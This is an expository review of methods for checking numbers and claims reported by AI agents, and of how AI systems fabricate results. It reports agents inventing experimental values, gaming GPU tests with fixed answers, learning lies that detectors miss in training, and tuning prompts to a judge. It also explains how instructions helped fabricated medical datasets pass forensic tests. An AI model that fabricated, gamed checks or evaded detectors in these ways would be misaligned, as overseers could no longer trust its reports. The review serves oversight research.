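A simple way to check a number that an AI agent reports is to search the agent's files for it. This search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. It also accepted 88% of the false numbers that the researchers made by slightly changing the last digits of reported ones. The files contain so many numbers that almost any plausible value appears somewhere in them.

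The researchers therefore built a stricter checker, which also tests whether a match describes the right result:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It scores how well the words around the number in the paper match the entry's label and file name.
3. It repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one. For 0.8749, these include 0.8747 and 0.8751.
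4. It certifies the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every false value.

The score is the number of shared words divided by √(*u* × *w*), where *w* is the number of different words in the text around the reported number and *u* is the number of different words in that text and the entry combined. For example, if the text has 8 different words, the entry has 5 and they share 4, then *u* is 9 and the score is 4/√72, or 0.47. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and the checker certified it because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify it.

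Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. It certified only 1.3% of the false values. But it covered only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the claims it didn't certify were also traceable. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted about 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker certified 7.

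A check that sees only the finished paper is much less able to catch misattributed numbers. A misattributed number comes from a real calculation, so it usually has the right form, range and number of decimals. It fails an arithmetic check only if it conflicts with another number in the paper, such as a percentage improvement that the agent calculated from the correct figures. Suppose a set of checks catches 30% of numbers with no source but none of the misattributed ones. With 81% of unsupported numbers misattributed, it would catch less than 6% of all unsupported numbers.

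### Fabrication in automated research

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave a coding agent 144 AI-written papers with their code. The agent extracted 6,978 claims, compared them with the code and stored results, and reran experiments where necessary. It confirmed half of the claims, labelled 21.2% as fabricated, and could not settle the other 28.8%.

Human experts reviewed 144 cases that the agent had flagged as fabrications and agreed with 142 of them, a precision of 98.6%. They did not search for fabrications that the agent had missed, so its catch rate is unknown.

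The 21.2% also includes errors that are not fabrications in the sense used here, because Chen and colleagues count any mismatch between a paper and its code or results, including programming bugs and misreported numbers. But much of what they found was plainly invented. In the largest category, 44.6% of the cases used simulated or fixed values in place of part of an experiment. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, which its code produced by adding random noise to a fixed rate of 85%. No check on the number's form or arithmetic could have detected this.

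Of the 1,479 claims labelled as fabricated, only about six (0.4%) had a mathematically impossible value as their main fault. This figure may understate how many the checks would catch, because the agent assigned each claim to one category and did not systematically run tests such as GRIM, so other claims may also have been impossible. Still, it suggests that few fabrications in such papers are obvious from the numbers alone.

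AI reviewers, which mostly relied on the text, did somewhat better. Of 1,027 fabrications in 38 conference papers, they raised concerns about 142 (13.8%). They noticed 32.5% of the misreported results but only 10.2% of the experiments that differed from their description. Most of the reviews that raised these concerns pointed to contradictions within the paper, and only 4.1% mentioned a mismatch with the code.

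Fixed values in place of real work were common in the papers that Chen and colleagues checked, but the judge in *Into the Unknown* found them in only about 1% of its checks for them. The age of the systems may explain part of the difference. Many of the papers in Chen and colleagues' collection came from systems built in 2024 and 2025, and the newest system had a rate of only 0.4%. If newer agents more often do the work and then misreport it, checking the finished text alone will become less useful, but checking it against the agent's files will still be worthwhile.

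### A theoretical limit

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether any program could reliably detect false output after learning only from true statements. Their setup has many possible "worlds", each a set of true statements, and one of them is the actual world. The detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each step, it outputs a guess about whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

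They proved that this is possible only if the detector can also work out which world it is in, and earlier results show that for most collections of worlds it cannot. A numbered list of statements illustrates the difficulty. In World 1 only the first statement is true, in World 2 only the first two are, and so on, while in one last world they are all true. The language model produces every statement on the list.

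A detector that keeps seeing statement 1 must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates, since this may be World 1. Once it does, statement 2 appears, and the detector sees only these two until it reaches the same conclusion again. If this goes on for ever, every statement turns out to be true, yet the detector has wrongly accused the model infinitely often. (The paper's own example, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, does not work. The smallest multiple eventually appears, and it is the unknown number.)

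The conclusion reverses if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. The detector can then wait until the model produces one of them, and this method eventually succeeds for every countable collection of worlds.

Both results assume error-free examples, a detector with unlimited time and computing power, and a language model that answers no prompts. Karbasi and colleagues argue that real detection must be even harder. That argument is less convincing in practice, because a useful detector can make occasional mistakes, and the theorem does not rule out one that catches 90% of false statements. The positive result also has a practical weakness, because it sets no limit on how long detection may take.

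Impossibility checks avoid the problem by testing only whether the output could be true. For example, a program can reject a total that doesn't match the sum of its items without knowing whether the items are correct.

### How rare fabrication can be

How much to trust a flag also depends on how common fabrication is. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) describes a scan of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of the papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rates over time. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference. In 2025 the rate was one in 458, and between 1 January and 18 February 2026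 it was one in 277.

According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the audit used a program that looked up the database record for each reference's identifier, compared the two, then searched four databases for any references that did not match. The invented references were correctly formatted, named real researchers and had plausible dates, so impossibility checks would probably have caught few of them.

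The true rate may well be higher. The program skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, according to HealthDay (2026), and the researchers estimated its precision but not its catch rate, according to Practical Neurology. If the estimated precision of 91% holds for all 4,046 flagged references, the program raised fewer than four false alarms per million references checked.

Few checks are that reliable. Suppose a check catches 30% of the papers with an invented reference. The share of its flags that are right then depends on the year and on how many sound papers it wrongly flags:

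| Period | Papers with an invented reference | Flags that are right, at a 1% false-alarm rate | Flags that are right, at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1% | 10% |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 6% | 40% |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 10% | 52% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, nine out of ten flags would still be wrong in 2026. Passing the check would also be weak evidence, lowering the chance of an invented reference only from 1 in 277 to about 1 in 390.

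The same check would be far more useful on references that a model has just written. Earlier studies that Topaz and colleagues cite found that models invented 30% to 69% of such references in biomedicine. Even at 30%, if a check had the same catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 93% of the references it flagged would be invented.

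## Whether models learn to pass the checks

A check can start to catch a smaller share of fabrications even if the check itself stays the same. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes it detects. A program may regenerate a failed output until one passes. Someone may tell the model what the checks look for, or a developer may reward the model for passing them during training. Of these four causes, only training teaches the model to pass a particular check.

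### Stronger models make fewer slips

A model that is better at arithmetic is more likely to add up its invented figures correctly, so ordinary progress unintentionally weakens a sum rule.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect with model judges. Fifteen models attempted mathematics problems, and the same models judged the solutions without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker models' solutions more often contained surface errors, such as self-contradictions. In the examples the researchers studied, stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

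Fixed tests have the same problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks whose original tests are incomplete, and used a larger set of tests to find out which programs were correct. The original tests caught 98.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, but only 69% of those by GPT-4o.

Unlike a check digit, a detector that gives a score has a threshold that can be reset for a new model. With 16 of 19 automatic scorers, a stronger model's wrong mathematics answers passed a fixed threshold more often than a weaker model's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each model.

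A pass can still be better evidence when it comes from a stronger model. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that programs that passed the HumanEval tests were more often wrong if a weaker model had written them. This is compatible with Iyengar's result because weak models write many more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model gets 900 of 1,000 programs wrong, a strong one gets 100 wrong, and correct programs always pass. At the measured rates, about 14 of the weak model's wrong programs pass along with its 100 correct ones, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. About 31 of the strong model's wrong programs pass along with its 900 correct ones, so 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

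That advantage depends on the strong model being wrong less often, and more capable models do not always fabricate less. In the GPU study, Hari and colleagues flagged 104 to 139 attempts per configuration in which GPT-5.2 returned a fixed answer instead of computing one. Weaker models rarely did this, probably because making such an answer pass takes some skill. If the strong model in the example were wrong as often as the weak one, 74% of its passing programs would be wrong.

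### Retrying until an output passes

Suppose a model fabricates every time it attempts a task, and a check catches each attempt with probability *s*, independently of the others. The chance that all of the first *k* attempts fail is *s* multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance that at least one passes is:

P(pass within *k* tries) = 1 − *s*<sup>*k*</sup>

A check digit catches 90% of random inventions. With ten tries, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%.

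| Catch rate per attempt | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 97% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |

Suppose a model fabricates on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and every sound output passes on the first try. With one try per task, the check digit lets through 10 fabrications, or 1.1% of the accepted outputs. With up to ten tries, it lets through 65, or 6.7%.

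Retries do less harm if the model sometimes does the work. Suppose it fabricates half of its attempts at a task and the check catches 90% of those. Out of 100 attempts, 50 sound answers and 5 fabricated ones pass, so an accepted answer has a 9% chance of being fabricated, however many attempts the program allows. Stroebl and colleagues likewise argue that resampling code cannot reduce the chance that a passing answer is wrong. This problem does not arise when the check never passes a wrong answer, as with a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs.

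Over a mixture of tasks, retries do make the accepted answers worse, because the tasks that need many attempts are mostly those at which the model rarely succeeds. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of passing answers that are wrong. If the model solves a task with probability *α* and the check passes a wrong answer with probability *ε*, the share is:

(1 − *α*)*ε* / [*α* + (1 − *α*)*ε*]

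When *ε* is 5%, about 5% of passing answers are wrong on a task the model solves half the time, but 83% are wrong on a task it solves 1% of the time. With four attempts, the model produces a passing answer to the harder task only 22% of the time, so the task usually drops out. With 64 attempts, it produces one 98% of the time. This matters a great deal for training data, the paper's subject, because if developers keep passing answers as examples for the next model, heavy retrying fills the training set with wrong answers to hard problems.

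Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts to make. They assigned a benefit to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed, and ignored computing time. The best number was often below ten. For weak models, it could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the benefit of a correct one.

Real attempts are not independent, which can limit the damage from retrying. Llama-3-8B solved the average problem in a set of 128 mathematics problems on 27% of its attempts. Within ten tries it solved 61% of the problems, according to Iyengar, because it almost never solved 44 of them. If the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96%. Fabrications may likewise vary in how hard they are to catch. If a check catches 90% of fabrications because it always catches nine kinds out of ten and never the tenth, a model that keeps producing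 the same kind gains nothing from retrying. In that case 10% of fabrications pass within ten tries, compared with 65% if attempts were independent.

The wrong answers that pass a check are those it cannot catch, so running it again helps little. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated the effect for a judge that examines the same answer several times. In the calculation, half of the answers are right, and the judge accepts all of those and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. If its verdicts were independent, 99.8% of the answers it accepted five times in a row would be right. With a moderate correlation between the verdicts, this falls to 95.3%, or about 20 times as many errors. Using different judges may not solve this either. Iyengar analysed 11,015 wrong mathematics answers, and a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight model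 judges.

Attempts can also build on each other. A model that learns its check digit is wrong can rule that digit out, so it is certain to pass within ten tries. Hari and colleagues observed that once an agent had exploited the test in one attempt, its later attempts tended to inherit the exploit.

The retry formula applies even to a model that is usually honest. Suppose a model declines to invent a missing value nine times out of ten, but the schema has no way to say "unknown". The validator then accepts every invention and rejects every honest refusal, which triggers another try. After ten tries, the program again has a 65% chance of having accepted an invention.

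### Telling a model the rules

Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, tested how much better a model fabricates data when told what examiners look for. They had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional studies of eye treatments, then ran 304 forensic tests on them, of which 103 (33.9%) found signs of fabrication. They used the results to write detailed instructions for a customised version of the model, which generated 12 new datasets. Only 14 of the 304 tests (4.6%) found signs of fabrication in the new datasets, and four of the 12 passed as authentic.

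The study describes this as 29.3% fewer signs of fabrication, but 29.3 is the difference in percentage points. The number of signs fell by 86%.

The tests looked for both impossible data, such as a wrongly calculated age, and data that was only suspicious, such as a first visit on a Sunday or a mismatch between a patient's name and sex. The totals combine the two, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding impossible values. A single instruction to calculate ages from dates of birth would probably remove most of the age errors, but realistic relationships between many medical measurements are harder to specify. Some of the refined datasets still had suspiciously shaped distributions.

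Instructions can also tell a model not to cheat. Hari and colleagues repeated their GPT-5-mini experiments with two added instructions. One forbade solutions that only called existing library functions, and the other forbade gaming, such as skipping part of the computation. Out of 2,360 attempts per configuration, the number flagged changed as follows:

| Configuration | Library calls only | Gaming |
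|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 113 → 8 | 9 → 1 |
| With a simplified programming language | 345 → 51 | 50 → 95 |
| With guidance based on the speed-of-light bound | 15 → 10 | 3 → 11 |
| With both | 63 → 26 | 35 → 19 |

Attempts that used only library calls became less common in every configuration. Gaming fell in two configurations and rose in two, and the total rose from 97 to 126. One plausible reason is that "write your own kernel" is a specific rule, whereas "do not game the test" does not specify what counts as gaming.

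The table shows that the instructions did not reliably prevent gaming, but the increase from 50 to 95 is less certain evidence that they backfired. If an attempt broke both rules, the researchers counted it only under library calls, so removing those calls could move it into the gaming column. They also ran each configuration once per prompt and used a model to judge what was gaming.

Instructions have sometimes worked better. In *ImpossibleBench*, a strict prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of exercises. But in *PhantomFill*, an instruction not to guess often made no difference.

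### Training with a check in the reward

Training a model against a detector could make it honest or teach it to produce falsehoods that the detector misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports both outcomes. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples in which someone asks a model about background information it has, such as a log of a fault in an app. Each example has a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the background.

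Their lie detector was a small statistical model that read the language model's internal activity. They used it to label the training data, with a reward of 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie that the detector missed and −1 for a lie that it caught. The higher reward for an undetected lie imitates human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood when they don't recognise it. The researchers then trained models on these preferences and had GPT-4o judge whether the new answers were deceptive. Three of the trained models came out as follows:

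| Training method | Detector's catch rate | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those with the highest scores. This produced overwhelmingly deceptive models once the detector's catch rate fell below about 70–75%. With DPO, the model learns only from ready-made pairs of answers, so it has less chance to learn what the detector misses. Deception stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

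The outcome also depended on how strongly training penalised the model for moving away from an honest starting point. With a catch rate of about 70%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. When the catch rate was about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. Reaching that catch rate raised false alarms from 0.1% to 1% of truthful answers.

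A fairly good detector was not enough, probably because the models learned which kinds of lie it missed. If a model could not tell which lies the detector would catch, the average reward for a lie would be 2(1 − *c*) − *c*, or 2 − 3*c*, where *c* is the catch rate. This exceeds the reward of 1 for the truth only if the catch rate is below one third, but the models turned deceptive when the catch rate was about twice that. The catch rate on lies written before training therefore did not reliably predict the catch rate afterwards.

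In this set-up, an undetected lie always received a higher reward than the truth. Even the honest models told the truth because training had not led them to these lies, and longer or more effective training might have done so.

The exact threshold may not apply elsewhere, because Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to be honest. They were unsure what would happen with larger models, since detectors work better on them but the models may also need fewer examples to find what the detectors miss. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a follow-up by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), used a more realistic coding task in which models cheat without any direct reward for deception. Training against a detector again produced honest models in some cases and concealed deception in others.

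None of the studies described so far used a schema, date or arithmetic check as a training reward and then measured fabrication. The closest are OpenAI's training on complicated schemas and the *CUDA-L1* project. OpenAI did not report how its training affected fabrication, and in *CUDA-L1* a reward for speed led to kernels that exploited the timing measurement.

The results with lie detectors may be a poor guide to fixed rules. A model must find a learned detector's gaps by trial and error, but anyone can state the rule for a check digit in one sentence. A model that learns to calculate the digit passes every time, so the catch rate could fall from 90% to zero. But a model rewarded for correct totals might instead learn to read the figures on an invoice more carefully. The pass rate would rise in both cases, so an experiment would have to compare the trained model's figures with the source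 documents, and include documents with missing figures to see whether the model invents them.

### When consistency costs more than honesty

Making up a consistent record also takes effort. If it takes more effort than the real work, pressure to pass the checks favours honesty.

Matthias Wjst relied on a version of this argument after an earlier study used GPT-4 to invent a trial of cornea transplants. A press commentary had warned that such tools would make fake data very easy to produce. In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, he replied that making a credible dataset is much more complicated, and listed seven flaws in the invented trial. For example, some patients' surnames did not match their sex, operations took place at weekends, and no values were missing.

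Wjst later co-authored the study by Taloni and colleagues, in which four of the 12 refined datasets passed. Finding the flaws took experts a good deal of work, but once they had written the instructions, they could use them for any number of datasets. Making a consistent fake may therefore take a lot of work the first time and very little after that.

A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Suppose an honest attempt costs *h* and always passes, while an invented one costs *f* and passes with probability 1 − *s*. A model that invents values blindly needs 1/(1 − *s*) attempts on average, so honesty is cheaper when:

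*h* < *f* / (1 − *s*)

A model that invents numbers at random needs ten attempts on average to pass a single check digit. It needs about 2,000 to pass GRIM with six invented means from groups of 28 people, so calculating the real means could well take less effort if the data are already in a file.

A model that invents the individual answers and calculates the means from them passes checks on the means at the first attempt, and passing checks on the standard deviations and *p*-values takes little extra work. Linked constraints are hard to satisfy only for a model that invents the linked figures separately. Questioning real people takes days, so for surveys and clinical trials, consistent fabrication is far quicker than doing the study.

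The argument is strongest when the model cannot choose the facts that the check depends on. Zhou and colleagues mention factorisation, where checking an answer is far easier than finding it. If a user asks for the prime factors of 8,051 and the model answers 83 and 97, the checker multiplies them, gets 8,051 and confirms that both are prime. This is an impossibility check because it uses only the question, the answer and arithmetic, but no wrong answer can pass it. Guessing is hopeless for very large numbers, so a model that passes has to find the factors somehow. Formal proofs work similarly.

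Quotations are a weaker example. A model can most easily pass a search of the source text by quoting it honestly, copying a sentence word for word. But it can still attach that sentence to a claim the sentence doesn't support. Checking an agent's reported numbers against its result files similarly makes them harder to invent, unless the agent can write invented results into those files.

Making the real work easier may also help. With the original prompt, guidance based on the speed-of-light bound reduced GPT-5-mini's gaming from 9 attempts to 3 for the basic agent, and from 50 to 35 when it used the simplified language. Hari and colleagues suggest that the structured guidance discourages models from looking for shortcuts. But with the anti-gaming instructions, there was more gaming with the guidance than without it in one of the two comparisons (11 attempts instead of 1).

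The comparison also changes when the model cannot do the work at all, because the only honest option is to say so. Admitting this takes almost no effort, but it helps the model pass only if the check accepts it. In *ImpossibleBench*, for example, GPT-5 cheated much less often when it could stop and ask for human help. If the check rejects an admission of failure, only a consistent fabrication can pass, and stricter rules only make the fabrication more consistent.

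## Where the checks sit in an automated oversight pipeline

A consistent fabrication can pass every impossibility check, so developers run other tests after these checks. An oversight pipeline is the sequence of automatic checks, model judges and human reviewers that an output goes through before anyone uses it. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) propose one for argument graphs, which are diagrams of how the statements in a text support or attack each other. Fixed rules test every graph, a logic program tests those that pass, and a model reviews only what neither can decide. Models debate a question only if the system is uncertain, and a person settles whatever remains open.

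### One output from start to finish

Suppose the agent in the made-up survey at the start never questioned anyone. A simple pipeline might treat its summary like this:

| Stage | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Are the dates, totals and ISBN consistent? | Three failures, which the agent corrects |
| Lookup | Does the ISBN belong to a book of survey questions? | Yes |
| Model judge | Does the agent's activity log support the summary? | Doubtful, since the log shows no questions going out |
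| Human review | Did anyone answer? | No, the survey service has no responses |

The fixed rules helped little here because the agent's corrections only made the fabrication more consistent. The log and the survey service's records revealed it, but they are useful evidence only if the agent cannot edit them.

After this case, the developer could have a program compare every reported number of respondents with the survey service's records. This lookup needs access to the service but no judgement, so a person no longer has to do it.

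### Which check should run first

If a pipeline stops at the first failure, later checks run only on the outputs that earlier ones let through. Let check A cost *a* per output and reject a share *r* of outputs, and let check B cost *b* and reject a share *s*. The average cost per output is then:

A first: *a* + (1 − *r*)*b*

B first: *b* + (1 − *s*)*a*

Running A first uses fewer resources when *sa* < *rb*, or equivalently *a*/*r* < *b*/*s*. Each ratio is the amount of resources a check uses per rejection, so the check with the lower ratio should go first. *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) extends this to any number of checks that reject independently. Swapping two neighbouring checks that are in the wrong order reduces resource use, so the sequence that uses the fewest resources runs the checks from the lowest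 ratio to the highest.

Suppose a sum rule costs 1 and rejects 5% of outputs, and a model judge costs 100 and rejects 40%. A rejection costs 20 with the sum rule and 250 with the judge, so the sum rule should go first:

| Order | Calculation | Average cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule, then judge | 1 + 0.95 × 100 | 96 |
| Judge, then sum rule | 100 + 0.60 × 1 | 100.6 |

Running the sum rule before the judge, rather than after it, saves less than 5%. Using the judge alone would cost 100 per output, so adding the sum rule saves only 4. A check that rejects 5% of outputs can save at most 5% of the cost of the later checks. But the sum rule costs only 1% as much as the judge, so it still lowers the total cost if it rejects more than 1% of outputs.

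The order of checks should depend on both how much compute each one uses and how often it rejects an output. If one check uses 1 unit of compute and rejects one output in a thousand, and another uses 10 units and rejects 20%, running the second first uses an average of 10.8 units per output, compared with 10.99 for the reverse order. In 500 simulations with 50 checks each, Paranjape and colleagues found that sorting by compute alone was always somewhat worse than the best order, while sorting by rejection rate alone occasionally used an extremely large amount of compute.

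With two checks, the calculation doesn't require independence, because only the first check's rejection rate affects the total compute. Overlap matters with three or more checks. Two sum rules that reject the same outputs both look worthwhile on their own, but the second rejects nothing once the first has run.

Database engineers use the same rule to order the filters in a search, but they have to estimate the rates. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) notes that the ordering problem is solved only when the rates and the processing each filter needs are known exactly. *Adaptive filter ordering in Spark* (2019) estimates them by running every filter on a small share of the records, including those that an earlier filter would have removed. A pipeline could test its checks the same way, which would also show which of them overlap.

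Fixed rules take almost no compute, so it also makes sense to run all of them, report every failure together, and stop only before the stages that need much more. The survey summary broke three fixed rules, and an agent given these failures one at a time would need three rounds of correction.

### Speed, reasons and firm verdicts

Cheap checks are also fast and can locate faults exactly, which is probably worth more than the saving. Bąba and Chudziak compared a fixed validator with a model reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 112 argument graphs that people had drawn up. The validator took about 1 millisecond per graph and the reviewer took 2,758. A check that fast can run every time an agent changes a document, and reporting the exact location of a fault makes it easier to correct.

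The reviewer caught 96% to 100% of the planted faults, depending on the type, although the graphs were small, with three to ten statements each. It also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and it changed its verdict on 6.2% of the correct graphs when given the same graph again. The validator flagged none of the correct graphs and gave the same verdict on them each time.

A fixed rule also gives the same result however persuasive the paper is. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had an agent write papers about experiments that never took place, and model reviewers accepted up to 18% of them. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance.

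Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a similar problem in systems where one model rewrites another's instructions to raise a judge's score. The rewriting model learned which technical terms raised the score and put them into every explanation. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding defects. Wahi's remedy is to let a failed mechanical check overrule a judge's approval, but never the reverse.

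This ordering of authority works only if the mechanical check is reliable. In Panda's tests, one rule flagged all 43 genuine company accounts, and a rule like that should not overrule anyone.

### The same check in different places

The best evidence on where to put a check comes from Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, a November 2026 study of AI agents that revise research papers. The agent attaches a short program, called a recipe, to every number it adds or changes. The recipe calculates the number from the experiment's raw results. A checker then does the following:

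1. It runs the recipe and tests whether the result rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It confirms that the recipe read at least one data file, and that the files it used have not changed since the session began.
3. It rejects recipes that contain the printed number or do their own rounding.

In one session, the paper gave an improvement of 0.80 points, but the recipe returned 0.749682. The checker reported both figures, and the agent changed the figure in the paper to 0.75.

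Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers. Of these, 96 made the paper's own method look better and the other 42 were slips in the last digit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each paper in response to a model's review. The researchers compared five placements of a number check with no check and with a placebo, which refused edits at random. Four of the placements used the recipes, while the fifth was an audit by a larger model, Opus 5.5, after the session:

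| Placement | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Optional tool | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals (placebo) | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit after the session | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic feedback after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic blocking of bad edits | 0 | 19.9 |
| Numbers filled in from the recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

Offering the tool was no better than having no check, since the difference between 3.08 and 2.96 could easily be chance. Running the same check automatically removed every error. Blocking an edit worked no better than sending a message after it, and took more than twice as many turns because the agent had to repeat the refused edits. The audit removed almost all the errors but also led the agent to change 14 numbers that their recipes supported, 13 of them because of a single disagreement about which models to count.

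The result held when the prompt included a note from the lead author telling the agent not to weaken the headline results. With automatic feedback, the agent corrected all 96 flattering errors and never altered a recipe to fit a wrong number. With the optional tool, it left 43 of the 96 uncorrected.

Other models made better use of the tool. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, left about one error in seven, and Opus left none, though it revised only eight papers. Nguyen and Bagci did not test Haiku or Opus without a check, so both might have corrected the errors anyway. With automatic feedback, no model left any errors.

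Model reviewers were a poor substitute for the check. In a separate test on 60 papers, the researchers changed five numbers in each to contradict the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one wrong number, but the average score fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100, depending on the reviewer. Scores from two reviews of the same unchanged paper differed by 2 to 5 points. An agent that keeps a revision whenever its score rises would therefore get almost no signal that a number was wrong.

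This check does more than test for impossibility. An improvement of 0.80 points is possible, so the checker could reject it only by calculating the correct value from the raw data. That calculation also made its message unusually helpful. A sum rule does not show which number to change, so an agent could respond by adjusting an invented table until it adds up. Automatic feedback may therefore work less well with impossibility checks. Running them automatically should still help, because errors go uncaught when a check is not run.

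The planted errors were also a favourable test, because each was in a number that already had a correct recipe. On 300 numbers that agents had added or changed during earlier revisions, the check caught 12 of the 13 errors that two model auditors agreed on, while matching the numbers against stored values caught only one. But the check can miss an error if the recipe calculates the wrong thing. It passed one recipe that counted 14 data series where the sentence meant 12 distinct ones.

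### What to do when an output fails

The best response depends on what the failure shows:

| Failure | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Broken JSON | Ask the model to try again |
| No value for a required field | Accept "unknown" if the source does not contain the value |
| Total that does not match its parts | Return to the source figures |
| Quotation missing from the source | Reject it and examine the rest of the output |
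| Running time below the speed-of-light bound | Have someone review the code and the bound |

Rejecting an output is the safest option when nobody needs it urgently. Retrying keeps the work moving, but ten tries give a model that guesses check digits a 65% chance of passing, so retries need a limit. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a filter for a mental-health chatbot in which a model first answers 16 factual questions about a reply. If the answers are badly formatted, the program asks the model once more. If they still can't be read, the program leaves them out of the decision.

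Wahi allows three revisions and then restores the last version that worked. The rewriting model retains the earlier objections, which makes revision efficient but also means it can learn what this judge will accept. A version that passes on the third attempt may therefore suit the judge better without having improved.

Of the combinations of model and format that Usman tested, only GPT-5.5 with an "unknown" option produced neither inventions nor broken records. When asked to describe phone calls that nobody had transcribed, Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the required fields and returned valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A validator would reject this record, but a pipeline could recognise it and pass the case to a person. Developers could include such a reply in the schema from the start.

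A system can also weaken a claim until the evidence supports it. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a research agent that compares each claim in its paper with a recorded source. If a claim goes beyond its source, the agent restates it more cautiously. This works for a conclusion that overstates a real result, but a claim about an invented experiment has to be removed because no evidence supports even a weaker version.

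Escalation to a person works only if that person checks the output carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers using either passages from the source or a model's explanations. Both saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. A reviewer should therefore see the broken rule and the relevant part of the source before any model's explanation.

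### Who writes and maintains the rules

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, has long applied fixed rules on a very large scale. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers it, uses Medically Unlikely Edits to limit how many units of a service one provider can bill for one patient on one day. A limit that follows from anatomy, such as two knee replacements, is close to an impossibility check. Other limits only mark amounts that are very rare on correct claims.

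According to CMS's *Medicare NCCI FAQ Library*, the agency issues new versions of its billing rules four times a year and keeps the old ones in a public archive. It usually sends proposed changes to medical societies for comment. Anyone who thinks a limit is wrong can propose another value with reasons and evidence. For some limits, providers can use a special code to bill for a justified excess. This upkeep takes work, but without it a rule can go on rejecting valid claims long after medical practice has changed.

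Subject experts are often not programmers. In the mental-health filter, clinicians can themselves edit the rules that turn the model's 16 answers into a decision. Because the same answers always lead to the same decision under a given set of rules, a program can test whether an edit has accidentally changed any earlier decision. The test cannot correct a wrong answer from the model.

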